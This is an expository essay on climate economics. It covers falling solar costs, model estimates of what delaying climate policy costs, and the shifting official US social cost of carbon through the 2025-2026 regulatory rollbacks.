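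Chinese companies built factories to supply Germany and other European markets, with help from local governments and cheap loans from state banks. When European countries cut their subsidies, the Chinese government supported demand at home, introducing a national guaranteed price for solar power in 2011. China now has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels.

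The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from 41.7 US cents a kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.3 cents in 2024. In June 2025 the investment bank Lazard estimated that electricity from a new solar farm in the United States cost 3.8 to 7.8 cents without subsidies, compared with 4.8 to 10.9 cents from an efficient gas plant. These figures leave out most of the cost of supplying power when the sun isn't shining. Chinese factories were selling panels for about ten cents a watt in 2025, but many were losing money, so part of the latest fall in panel prices reflects overcapacity rather than better technology.

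According to Way and colleagues, replacing fossil fuels quickly would now save the world trillions of dollars, even without counting avoided climate damage. They reached similar conclusions when they assumed that costs fall with time alone. Their result therefore supports using clean energy now that it is becoming cheap, but it doesn't show that the early subsidies made it cheap.

### Whether buying panels lowered their cost

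A learning curve shows that cost falls as total production rises, but causation can run in both directions. Nordhaus warned in 2009 that falling prices also make people buy more. Suppose panels became 11% cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to production, and total production grew by 44% a year in response. The data would show a 20% learning rate even though buying panels had no effect on their cost.

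François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American weapons production in the Second World War because falling prices could not explain its growth. The government bought planes and ships because it needed them. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to growing production and half to the passage of time. If the same split held for solar, ten years without any production would lower the cost of a $100 panel to about $56. Waiting would save $44 a panel, while continued growth would save $69.

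Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) studied the physical causes of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012, such as more efficient cells, cheaper silicon and larger factories. They found that research was the most important source of these improvements, that economies of scale were nearly as important after 2001, and that practice on the factory floor mattered less. They still credited subsidized markets with a large role, because growing sales gave companies a reason to fund research and build large factories. "Learning by doing" therefore poorly describes much of the fall in costs, but government purchases can lower costs even if workers learn little from repetition.

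The value of a subsidy depends heavily on the size of this effect. *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change* (Hahn, Hendren and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 US climate policies by the benefit each produced per dollar of net cost to the government. It valued the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $193 in 2020.

| US subsidy | Benefit per dollar without learning | Benefit per dollar with learning |
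|---|---|---|
| Wind power | $3.85 | $5.87 |
| Home solar panels | $1.45 | $3.86 |
| Electric cars | about $1 | about $1.40 |

The wind subsidy is a good investment whether or not learning is counted, while most of the measured benefit of subsidizing home solar panels comes from making later panels cheaper. Hahn and colleagues assume that production causes all of the drop in costs along the learning curve. If it causes only half, the benefit from learning is smaller.

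### Technologies that stayed expensive

Solar power is unusual in how much its cost has fallen. Way and colleagues report that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Oil companies have used carbon capture commercially for about 50 years, and it has not become cheaper. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as wind and solar did later, but its costs rose.

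Biofuels also disappointed their supporters. In 2007 the US Congress required fuel suppliers to use 16 billion gallons of fuel made from grass, wood and other plant waste in 2022. The industry never learned to produce it cheaply in large amounts, and regulators eventually cut the 2022 requirement to about 0.6 billion gallons, most of which was gas from landfills and similar sources.

A government that supports five technologies and succeeds with one has to count the cost of all five. But it can use past prices to help it choose, because technologies that have become cheaper at a steady rate tend to keep doing so. When Germany passed its law in 2000, solar panels had been getting cheaper for more than forty years. Panels are also small and mass-produced by the million, so manufacturers can test improvements quickly. A nuclear plant takes years to build, and its design often changes from one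 site to the next.

### Starting with the expensive option

Starting early on an expensive technology can make sense even if its cost will never fall. *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) models a government that must keep total emissions within a carbon budget. Cutting emissions requires long-lived equipment such as clean power plants and railways, and building it quickly costs more because skilled workers and factories are scarce.

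Suppose a country must replace 300 power plants and 100 industrial boilers within 30 years. If it spreads the work evenly, it has to replace ten plants a year but only three or four boilers. When the cost of each replacement rises with the number done that year, it makes sense to pay more for the next power plant than for the next boiler, because delaying the plants would mean rushing them later at an even higher cost. In one simulation, spending $25 to prevent a tonne of emissions in industry can be better than spending $15 a tonne in buildings, because industry has more emissions to remove and costs more to convert.

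Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compare this with a model that, like DICE, lets people choose a new level of emissions every year regardless of what they did before. Both have the same carbon budget and produce similar carbon prices.

| Model | Spending in the first year | Emissions cut in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Choose any level of emissions each year | $100 billion | 12 billion tonnes |
| Build long-lived equipment gradually | $300 billion | under 1 billion tonnes |

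In the more realistic model, initial spending is three times as high, and the immediate reduction in emissions is less than a tenth as large. A low carbon price today is therefore compatible with heavy early investment, and small early cuts in emissions don't prove that the spending was wasted.

In an article for VoxEU, they distinguish this argument from the one about learning. A country might build offshore wind farms hoping to make later ones cheaper, but it can also have reason to start early on a difficult sector even when it expects no technical progress. In that case, research alone is not enough, because somebody has to begin replacing the equipment.

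Early investment doesn't always require a subsidy. In the model, if companies know the carbon price will rise, they invest early so that they own clean equipment when the price is high. But real companies may doubt that future governments will keep raising the price. If they wait for proof, the country will have to replace its equipment later in a hurry, or miss its carbon budget.

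## What delay was estimated to cost

Economists estimating the cost of delay have asked three different questions, and answering one does little to answer the others. How much more does it cost to reach a fixed climate target after a late start? How much worse off are people when governments postpone the best policy, whatever warming results? And how much harm has climate change already done?

### Reaching the same target late

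To estimate the cost of a late start, modelers run an integrated assessment model twice with the same climate target. In one run, the carbon price starts immediately. In the other, it stays at zero until a later date, then jumps to a higher level and rises faster. Climate damage is about the same in both runs, so the difference in abatement cost is the cost of delay.

Jakob, Luderer and colleagues (2011) estimated the cost of delay in *Time to act now?*, using three models and a target of 450 ppm of carbon dioxide. In these models, postponing a global agreement until 2020 raised the cost by at least about half, and postponing it until 2030 made ambitious targets infeasible. Luderer and colleagues published similar results in 2012. The table shows how much abatement costs rose compared with a worldwide start in 2010.

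| Who starts when | Jakob and colleagues | Luderer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in 2020 | 43–700% | 50–700% |
| Rich countries in 2010, the rest in 2020 | 29–300% | 0 to about 200% |

A 700% increase means the late start costs eight times as much. Both studies used the same three models, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

In *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers combined 16 such studies, containing 106 pairs of model runs. Its main estimate, based on 58 of those pairs, was that each decade of delay raised the cost of reaching a target by 41% on average. Other methods gave increases of between 37% and 56%. For the loosest targets, above 600 ppm of carbon dioxide equivalent, the increase was about 24% a decade.

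These are percentages of the abatement cost, not of the whole economy. If reaching a target costs 2% of world consumption after an early start, a decade of delay raises that to about 2.8%. The council added the percentages instead of compounding them, so two decades of delay cost 82% more.

Estimates for single countries can be higher. Energy Innovation's *The Costs of Delay* estimates that the United States would spend nearly three-quarters more on equipment, operations and fuel if it began its transition to net zero in 2030 instead of 2021.

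Averages over a century also don't show how hard the first years after a delay would be. In 2013, Luderer and colleagues found that a 2°C policy adopted by 2015 would reduce world economic growth by a total of about 2% over its first decade. If governments waited until 2030, the reduction would be up to 7%.

A government can also respond to delay by relaxing its warming target. The Council of Economic Advisers used DICE to estimate that 3°C of warming instead of 2°C would cost an extra 0.9% of output every year. But a decade of emissions at the current rate adds only about 0.18°C, which by the same estimate costs about 0.16% of output a year.

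### Runs with no solution

Some models cannot reach a strict target after a long delay at any carbon price. Those runs produce no cost to average, so the Council of Economic Advisers left them out, along with runs in which delay raised the cost by more than 400%. The Council acknowledged that these exclusions arguably understated the cost of delay. A hypothetical example with five models shows how large the understatement can be.

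| Model | Extra cost after 10 years of delay | Extra cost after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 120% |
| D | 200% | no solution |
| E | no solution | no solution |
| Average of runs with a solution | 80% | 80% |
| Median of all five | 60% | 120% |

The average suggests that the second decade of delay adds no cost, although every model either shows the extra cost doubling or has already failed to find a solution. The median avoids this problem as long as most of the models still find a solution. The council's estimates rose when it used a statistical method that counted the missing runs as very expensive. The council also left a large comparison led by Keywan Riahi out of its average, because it could not calculate percentages from the published results.

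Researchers can also account for the failures by reporting the chance of success. Legal Planet's *In climate policy a stitch in time saves nine* (2013) describes a study that did this for the 2°C target. Starting emissions limits in 2025 instead of 2020 lowered the chance of meeting the target to 34%, and no feasible rise in the carbon price or improvement in energy technology made up for the five-year delay.

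However, a result of "no solution" depends on the model's assumptions as much as on the world. Leon Clarke and colleagues compared ten models in 2009. Three of them included the option of removing carbon from the air by burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. With a delayed start, two of these three could still reach 450 ppm of carbon dioxide equivalent, while none of the other seven could. Modelers can therefore make a late start feasible by assuming that a later generation will remove carbon on a large scale, which nobody has yet done. Many models of that period also greatly overestimated the future cost of solar power, which made late cuts look harder than they have turned out to be.

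### Nordhaus's fifty-year wait

The DICE model can be used to estimate how much people lose by postponing the best policy, because it doesn't assume a fixed target that may not be worth reaching.

In 2012 sixteen scientists and engineers argued against drastic action in *The Wall Street Journal*, writing that waiting fifty years had nearly the highest ratio of benefits to costs of any policy in Nordhaus's 2008 book. Nordhaus replied that the ratio was the wrong test. A project that costs $1 and returns $3 has a better ratio than one that costs $100 and returns $250, but the larger project's net gain is $148 greater. By his calculation, waiting fifty years would cost $4.1 trillion.

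Nordhaus wrote of this loss that "wars have been started over smaller sums." The economist David Friedman pointed out that it covers the whole world and a very long period. It comes to about $48 billion a year, or 0.05% of world output, if spread over the rest of this century, and about 0.02% if spread over the 250 years that Nordhaus's model seemed to cover.

Friedman's method assumes the economy grows at the discount rate. If it grows two percentage points more slowly, the $4.1 trillion is equivalent to losing about 0.1% of output every year, which is up to five times his figure but still small.

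Three of the sixteen, Roger Cohen, William Happer and Richard Lindzen, calculated an even smaller loss. They wrote that the best policy in Nordhaus's book was worth only $0.94 trillion more than a fifty-year delay and lowered warming by only about 0.1°C more. Since the best policy was worth about $3 trillion more than doing nothing, a government that waited fifty years would still get about two-thirds of the gain. Nordhaus then recalculated the loss from waiting with a newer version of the model and got $3.5 trillion.

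Delay costs little in DICE because the 2007 ramp starts so gradually that a government doing nothing until mid-century would miss only modest emissions cuts.

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the model's uncertainties. Cohen and his co-authors argued that climate sensitivity might be only 1°C, in which case the best policy would lose about $1 trillion. Later evidence has made a value that low very hard to defend. Friedman argued that uncertainty shrinks with time and is therefore a reason to wait. He also expected politicians to design worse policies than Nordhaus's, which would reduce the loss from waiting. Nordhaus thought the true cost of a fifty-year wait was higher than his estimate, because the model could not include undiscovered tipping points or the loss of places such as Venice.

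### Carbon as a risky asset

Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, treated carbon dioxide in the air as an asset with a negative return. Preventing a tonne of emissions reduces the amount of this asset and brings the largest benefit if the climate turns out to be fragile, so abatement works like insurance.

Such insurance is hard to value in standard models. In DICE, the parameter η represents how much people dislike both risk and differences between a poor present and a rich future. A planner who fears catastrophe should have a high η, but in the Ramsey rule a high η also raises the discount rate. With Nordhaus's values for impatience and growth, raising η from 2 to 5 lifts the discount rate from 5.5% to 11.5%, so the more fearful planner may spend less on protection.

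Daniel and colleagues separated the two attitudes with a formula devised by the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin:

U(t) = [(1 − β) × c(t)^s + β × (E[U(t+1)^a])^(s/a)]^(1/s)

Here U(t) is welfare from period t onward, c(t) is consumption in that period, β is the weight on the future, and E is the average over possible futures. The parameter s describes how willingly people shift consumption between periods, and the parameter a describes how willingly they accept risk. When s and a are equal, this formula gives the same choices as the standard formula.

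The value of preventing a tonne is then the average harm it would do, discounted at the interest rate on safe investments, plus a premium for harm that comes when people can least afford it. Suppose a tonne does $10 of harm in nine out of ten futures and $110 in the tenth, for an average of $20, ignoring discounting. If an extra dollar is worth three times as much in the bad future as in the others, preventing the tonne is worth $35, of which $15 is the premium.

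In the EZ-Climate model, a planner chooses how much to cut emissions at several dates from 2015 and learns in stages how fragile the climate is. Unlike the price on Nordhaus's ramp, the best carbon price starts high, usually rises briefly, and then falls over the following centuries.

The price falls for two reasons. First, nobody knows at the start how fragile the climate is, and bad news that comes late is more expensive because there is less time to respond. Early abatement protects against that, but the protection becomes less valuable as the uncertainty shrinks. Second, clean technology improves by at least 1.5% a year in the model, so the same cut costs less later. Without technical progress, the price falls more slowly.

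The starting price depends heavily on assumptions about catastrophe. Daniel and colleagues set a parameter for the most dangerous warming at 6°C, and admitted that treating this as a global tipping point was at best "unduly conservative" and at worst "arbitrary." *CO2 as a Risky Asset* tries to give the approach a stronger basis by building a new version of the model from the IPCC's latest assessment. It likewise objects that conventional models give people no way to hedge against climate damage.

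To measure the cost of delay, Daniel and colleagues set abatement to zero during the first period. They then calculated how much extra consumption people would need in each year of that period to be as well off as under the best policy. The last column is based on their figure of $40 trillion for annual consumption.

| Delay | Loss in each year of the delay | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% of consumption | $22 trillion |
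| 10 years | 23% | $92 trillion |
| 15 years | 36% | $216 trillion |

Doubling the delay from five years to ten roughly quadruples the total loss, because people need more compensation each year and need it for more years.

### A lower estimate, and the value of half an effort

In *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy*, Daniel, Litterman and colleagues (2026) estimate that a ten-year delay costs about 4% of consumption in each year of the delay, or $3.6 trillion annually. The 2019 estimate was 23%. The two models come from largely the same team but differ by a factor of nearly six, so neither estimate should be given much weight by itself.

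The two papers also differ on what happens to the carbon price after a delay. Delay lowers the next period's price in the 2019 model but raises it in the new one. Both papers warn against judging the cost of delay from the price. More damage raises the price and better technology lowers it, but neither effect shows how much people have already lost.

The benefit of partial action is a more robust result. In the new model, the best policy starts with a price of about $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2025. A price of only $63 cuts emissions by about 30%, roughly half the cut under the best policy, but avoids about two-thirds of the loss from doing nothing.

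The shape of the cost curve is enough to explain this. In these figures, doubling the cut triples the price, so the second half of the effort costs far more than the first. If each tonne does the same harm, half the cut then provides about 71% of the net benefit. The abatement cost formula in the 2007 version of DICE gives 70%. People who disagree about how much emissions should eventually fall can therefore agree that the first cuts are worth the most.

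### Why the estimates are so far apart

As Friedman presents it, Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of waiting fifty years is at most about 0.06% of output a year. Daniel and colleagues estimate that waiting ten years would cost 4% of consumption a year. The figures differ partly because Friedman spreads the loss over the rest of the century or longer, while Daniel and colleagues assign all of it to the decade of delay. If Nordhaus's $4.1 trillion were also assigned to one decade, it would come to about 0.5% of output a year.

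The rest of the gap comes mainly from differences in how much the best policy would achieve. When a government postpones the policy for a year, the loss is the harm the policy would have prevented minus the cost of preventing it. The estimates of this loss in the table are based on each model's price and cost curve and on fossil fuel emissions of 33 billion tonnes in 2010 and 38 billion in 2025.

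| | Nordhaus's 2007 ramp, 2010 | Daniel and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best price per tonne of CO₂ | $9 | $190 |
| Best cut in emissions | 14% | about 60% |
| Harm prevented in one year | $42 billion | $4.3 trillion |
| Cost of preventing it | $15 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Loss from waiting a year | $27 billion | $2.7 trillion |

This rough method gives a loss not far below the full model's $3.6 trillion. That is about 100 times the loss on Nordhaus's ramp, because the carbon price is 21 times as high and the emissions cut is more than four times as deep.

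Discounting accounts for some of the difference in price. Daniel and colleagues' 2019 model used an interest rate of about 3.1%, at which a dollar of damage a century from now is worth 4.5 cents today. At Nordhaus's working rate of 4%, it is worth 1.8 cents.

The models also treat damage differently. In DICE, damage rises smoothly with temperature, while in EZ-Climate the planet can cross a tipping point at any time, causing permanent damage. That risk raises the price most in the early years, when abatement can still prevent the crossing. Risk aversion gives these bad outcomes more weight, as in the example of the tonne worth $35.

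A reader cannot tell from the price alone which of these assumptions is responsible for it. In DICE-2023, which has no such premium for risk, a constant discount rate of 2% gives a social cost of carbon of about $176, close to Daniel and colleagues' $190. Someone who rejects their treatment of catastrophe may therefore still find delay very expensive, while heavy discounting may lead someone who accepts it to disagree.

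### Harm so far

Estimates of present damage rely less on forecasts. In *Who Bears the Burden of Climate Inaction?*, Clausing, Knittel and Wolfram (2026) estimate that recent climate change costs the average American household $400 to $900 a year. The range depends mainly on how much extreme weather they attribute to climate change.

| Cost per household | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Home insurance | 73–356 |
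| Insurance costs that businesses pass on | 32–145 |
| Taxes for disaster relief | 41–77 |
| Higher electricity prices | about 30 |
| Extra energy use | about 11 |
| Deaths from wildfire smoke | 65–100 |

The list leaves out costs such as hospital visits and lost workdays from smoke. Heat adds little to the total because milder winters have prevented about as many deaths as hotter summers have caused. Brookings' *Who bears the burden of climate inaction?* (2025), a summary of the conference draft, reports Clausing's view that the higher estimate may be "closer to the truth." Across about 130 million households, the national total is roughly $50 billion to $120 billion a year, or 0.2% to 0.4% of output.

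Delay since the 1990s accounts for very little of this. In the 1997 model by Ha-Duong and colleagues, the largest recommended cut for 2020 was 24%. If emissions had fallen steadily below their actual path from 1997 until they were 24% lower in 2020, people would have emitted about 100 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide, and the planet would now be only about 0.05°C cooler. But the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C would be about 230 billion tonnes instead of 130 billion, so most of the effect of past delay is still to come, as faster cuts or more warming.

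The UN Environment Programme estimated how delay had changed the required emissions cuts in its 2019 report on the gap between targets and policies. If countries had begun serious cuts in 2010, emissions would have had to fall by 0.7% a year until 2030 to be on course for 2°C, and by 3.3% a year for 1.5°C. After a decade without such cuts, the required rates were 2.7% and 7.6%. Losing half the available time would by itself roughly double the rate, but the rate for 2°C almost quadrupled because emissions had also grown.

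### A retracted estimate

A widely used estimate of worldwide climate damage failed in 2025. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, had estimated in *Nature* in 2024 that past emissions alone would make world income about 19% lower by mid-century than it would be without climate change. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had only just used this work to update its climate scenarios.

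The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains the study's two main faults. The wrong exchange rate for Uzbekistan's 1995 to 1999 figures produced a false jump in its economy, which had a disproportionate influence on the worldwide result. The study also treated neighboring regions as if their economies moved independently, which made the estimate look more precise than it was.

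After the three researchers corrected the data and methods, the central estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, so the researchers retracted the study in December 2025 and planned to submit a new version.

The wider range weakens the case that damage must be very large by mid-century, but it also allows losses far above those in DICE. The retraction does not affect the estimates of the cost of delay by Nordhaus or the Council of Economic Advisers, which are more than a decade older. The 17% figure describes losses from past emissions, which future cuts cannot prevent, so even if correct it would not measure the cost of waiting longer.

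### The world that acted early

Every estimate of the cost of delay compares a world in which governments delayed with one in which they acted early, and nobody has observed the second. Comparing countries does not solve this problem, because they all share the same climate and those that wait can benefit from others' early action. Germany, for example, paid for solar panels early, and countries that had waited benefited from the lower prices that followed.

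Models of what delay cost rely on assumptions that can err in either direction. Most assume that every country adopts the cheapest mix of measures as soon as policy begins. Governments acting in the 1990s would have wasted money on some measures, as the United States later did with biofuels, so the models may overstate the cost of waiting. But models that assume technology improves at the same pace regardless of policy understate that cost if early policy would have made solar power cheap sooner.

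The predictions are also hard to check. The council's 41% was an average over hypothetical policies, and by the time a delayed policy begins, technology and fuel prices have changed for other reasons. If cutting emissions in 2030 costs less than the 2014 models projected, that will not show that waiting saved money, because an earlier start might have lowered the cost further.

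## The US social cost of carbon under changing governments

A plan to start gently and tighten later depends on future governments to carry it out. The official US social cost of carbon is a useful test of such plans because the federal government has published values for future decades as well as for the present. The 2016 schedule put the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $50 in 2020, $60 in 2030 and $82 in 2050 (in 2018 dollars), but in 2020 agencies were using $7 or less.

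### How the number enters a regulation

A 1993 presidential order requires US agencies to assess whether the benefits of a proposed rule justify its costs. Agencies use the social cost of carbon to convert avoided emissions into a benefit in dollars, and nobody pays it as a charge. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, gives the example of a 2014 efficiency standard for walk-in coolers and freezers. The Department of Energy multiplied the tonnes of carbon dioxide the standard would prevent each year by that year's value per tonne, then discounted the results to the present. A rule that costs $30 for each tonne it prevents, and has no other benefits, would pass this test if the social cost of carbon were $51 a tonne but fail if it were $7.

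Agencies used the social cost of carbon in more than 60 major regulations, according to *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022). The figure also became the basis for federal tax credits for carbon capture and for state payments to nuclear plants.

Analysts calculate the social cost of carbon by projecting population, economic growth and emissions, estimating the warming and sea level rise from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and discounting the resulting harm to a single present value.

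### The official value since 2008

| Year | Central value per tonne of CO₂ | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | no common value | court ruling that the value is not zero |
| 2010 | $21 | average of three models, worldwide harm, 3% discount rate |
| 2013 | more than half as much again | newer versions of the same models |
| 2017 | $7, or about $1 at a higher discount rate | harm within the United States only |
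| 2021 | $51 | return to the pre-2017 values, adjusted for inflation |
| 2023 | $190 | new models and a 2% discount rate |
| 2025 | none | presidential order |

(The 2010 figure is for a tonne emitted that year, in 2007 dollars. The figures from 2017 onward are for a tonne emitted in 2020, in dollars of about that time.)

In 2008 a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule that put no dollar value on the carbon dioxide emissions it would prevent. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) quotes the judges' view that estimates varied but "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero." Agencies then chose their own values, which ranged from $0 to $159.

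The Obama administration set up a working group in 2009 to agree on one set of values. The group averaged the results of DICE, PAGE and a third model called FUND. It published a central value and a much higher one, taken from the 95th percentile of the models' results, to represent unlikely but very harmful outcomes. The 2013 revision adopted newer versions of the three models but kept the same discount rates.

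### Where the 2017 cut came from

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group and told agencies to follow the White House budget office's 2003 general guidance on cost-benefit analysis. EPA recalculated the social cost of carbon with the same three models, so its lower estimate did not reflect any new research on climate science or damages.

Counting only harm within the United States lowered the social cost of carbon for 2020 from $50 to $7. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% lowered it further, to about $1. Senator Whitehouse's office (2020) criticized EPA for using that figure in its case for repealing limits on power plant emissions.

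A government may reasonably decide that its rules should serve its own citizens, and the 2003 guidance tells agencies to focus on domestic effects. But GAO notes that the guidance also lets them report effects abroad separately and use lower discount rates for rules that affect future generations. A purely domestic value is also hard to calculate, because, as the US National Academies of Sciences advised in 2017, it would have to include migration caused by instability abroad and the emissions cuts that other countries make in response to American ones. At a domestic value of $7 a tonne, for example, a rule that costs $20 a tonne is still worth adopting if each tonne it prevents leads other countries to prevent nearly two more.

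### What raised the value to $190

The Biden administration restored the old values in 2021 as a stopgap. EPA's 2023 replacement used new projections, a new climate model, three new sets of damage estimates and lower discount rates. National Review complained in *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) that EPA never showed how much each change had contributed to the increase. The complaint had some merit, since EPA's value for 2050 was more than three times the previous one even though EPA assumed far lower emissions.

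Rennert and colleagues had published such a breakdown for their own model, which supplied one of EPA's three sets of damage estimates and produced a similar total. They started from the 2016 version of DICE and changed one part at a time.

| Step | Value per tonne | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 version | $44 | |
| New climate model and projections, 3% discount rate | $59 | 11% |
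| New damage estimates | $80 | 15% |
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 3% | $185 | 74% |

The discount rate's 74% share depends partly on the order of the steps. The lower rate multiplies the value by 2.3, which adds more dollars when it comes last because the earlier steps have already raised the base. If each step had the same proportional effect in any order, putting the discount rate first would reduce its share to 41%. Starting from the official $51, which also used a 3% rate, leads to a similar conclusion. New science and projections raise the value to $80, and the lower discount rate accounts for the rest of the increase.

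EPA's three new sets of damage estimates have similar totals partly because large differences between them happen to cancel, so the estimates are less settled than they look. At a 2% discount rate, the three sets give between $190 and $200 for a tonne emitted in 2020. But for a tonne emitted in 2030, one set attributes $179 of the harm to health and $4 to farming, while another attributes $104 to health and $103 to farming.

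The discount rate depends on both evidence and choice. The 3% in the 2003 guidance was roughly what long-term government debt had earned, after inflation, over the previous 30 years. Those returns later fell, so the same method now gives a lower rate. Data on interest rates cannot settle whether to use the return on government debt at all, or the 7% that private capital earned before tax. That is the old dispute between Nordhaus and Stern in another form. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, a statistical analysis of published estimates, shows how much such choices matter: one extra percentage point of pure time preference lowers the social cost of carbon by $112 a tonne of carbon, or about $31 a tonne of carbon dioxide.

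The swings of 2017 and 2021 thus came almost entirely from choices about whose harm to count and how to discount it. Only the rise to $190 was due in substantial part to research.

### The order to stop counting

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group for the second time. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies in a memo that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. The memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), adds that even where a court requires an agency to count tonnes of greenhouse gas, the agency should not convert them into dollars. Clark's stated reason was that uncertainty about economic growth, technology, discount rates and the effect of human emissions on the climate would make any dollar figure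 misleading.

Much of that uncertainty is real, but it is a reason to report a range of values. An agency that leaves the harm from emissions out of its dollar total of costs and benefits in effect counts that harm as zero, the one value the judges had ruled out in 2008.

The estimated harm from EPA's partial repeal of the 2024 carbon limits on power plants depends heavily on the value used for each tonne of carbon dioxide. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports an estimate by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, that the repeal could add 7.5 billion tonnes by 2047. If the value per tonne is held constant over time, the harm from those emissions comes to about $1.4 trillion at $190 a tonne, $380 billion at $51, $50 billion at $7 and $7.5 billion at $1, while under the 2025 instructions it is not counted.

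### The endangerment finding

On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which was the legal basis for limiting them. The first Trump administration had left the finding in place. One of EPA's arguments for the repeal was that regulating vehicles would be futile.

Almost any single rule changes global temperature very little. At the IPCC's ratio of warming to emissions, the 7.5 billion tonnes from the power plant repeal would warm the planet by about 0.003°C. The social cost of carbon adds up the harm from that warming to everyone it affects over centuries, which is how the estimated damage from the same tonnes can reach $1.4 trillion.

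A group of states including Massachusetts and California challenged the repeal in March, and the case was still pending on November 19, according to Jones. The case has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the repeal, reports that in April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. In July many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause. In their motion, quoted in part in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), they accuse EPA of replacing the analysis behind its futility argument after the public had commented on an earlier version.

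Opponents of regulation can also try to bind later governments. If the Supreme Court rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no power over greenhouse gases, a later president could not restore the endangerment finding without a new law. If the case is still open then, a new administration could begin reversing the repeal.

EPA has since extended the repeal to other sources of emissions. *Cruel Disregard for People's Health*, a statement by the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, says that EPA also proposed to give up its authority over carbon from coal and gas plants. Zycher (2026), in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*, reports that the administration announced in October that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production.

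This strategy carries a legal risk for the oil industry. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing oil companies for climate damage under state law, and the Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on October 5. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, points out that the Justice Department backs the companies by arguing that the Clean Air Act makes EPA the main regulator of greenhouse gases. EPA says the same law gives it no such role. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Chemnick that the department could still rely on the Constitution, but that its argument was now weaker.

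### A promise that later governments need not keep

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977. Suppose a government announces that it will never build flood defenses for houses on a flood plain. If people believe it, they build elsewhere and nobody needs the defenses. But if people build there anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People can foresee this, so the announcement does not stop them from building.

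A rising carbon price has the same weakness. When an increase is due, a government can please voters by keeping the price low, and companies that expect this will invest less in clean equipment from the start.

We can use the US record to estimate roughly how much to discount such a promise. Between 2010 and 2026, agencies used a worldwide estimate of climate harm for about 11 of 17 years. A company that expected those odds in 2016 would have treated the official $60 for 2030 as worth about $40. In the earlier example, waiting was the better choice only if the later government had at least a 59% chance of acting, assuming late action would prevent the whole loss. Eleven years in 17 is 65%, slightly above that threshold, but keeping an estimate in use is much easier for a government than cutting emissions deeply.

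On this view, a government that cares about the climate should take steps that its successors can't easily undo. It can build railways and power lines, sign long contracts, or keep buying an expensive technology until its price falls.

### Moving ahead of public support

The opposite interpretation is that policy was reversed because it had moved too far ahead of the public. France had a true policy ramp, a law that would have raised its carbon tax from €44.60 a tonne in 2018 to €86.20 by 2022. After weeks of "yellow vest" protests, the government cancelled the next increase and froze the tax.

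The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidized clean energy, passed without any Republican votes. Three years later Republicans in Congress ended its tax credits for new wind and solar farms early, although much of the investment had gone to districts they represented. They kept support for nuclear power and batteries, which had backers in both parties.

The history of the social cost of carbon only partly supports the idea that ambition provoked the reversals. President Trump withdrew a value of about $50 in 2017 as promptly as he withdrew one of $190 in 2025, although the moderate value should have lasted longer if ambition were the cause. He did respond more harshly in 2025, when he abolished the number instead of lowering it. But both withdrawals followed a change of party, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of the value's size from the effect of politics.

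### Which measures lasted

| Measure | Start | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish carbon tax | 1991 | rose to several times its original level |
| German 20-year solar contracts | 2000 | kept for existing owners, less generous for new ones |
| EU permit market | 2005 | tightened repeatedly |
| Spanish solar guarantees | 2007 | cut even for plants already built |
| US Clean Power Plan | 2015 | never took effect, repealed in 2019 |
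| US tax credits for wind and solar | 2022 | ended early for new projects, kept for existing ones |
| US power plant carbon limits | 2024 | largely repealed in 2026 |

A government can start with a mild carbon policy and tighten it later, as Sweden and the EU did. Sweden introduced its carbon tax at about 250 kronor a tonne, in a reform that also cut income taxes, and charged industry less. The EU at first gave away so many permits that their price fell almost to zero in 2007. It then cut the total number of permits faster, by 1.74% a year from 2013 and by 4.3% a year from 2024. By 2024, the power stations and factories in the market emitted about half as much as in 2005.

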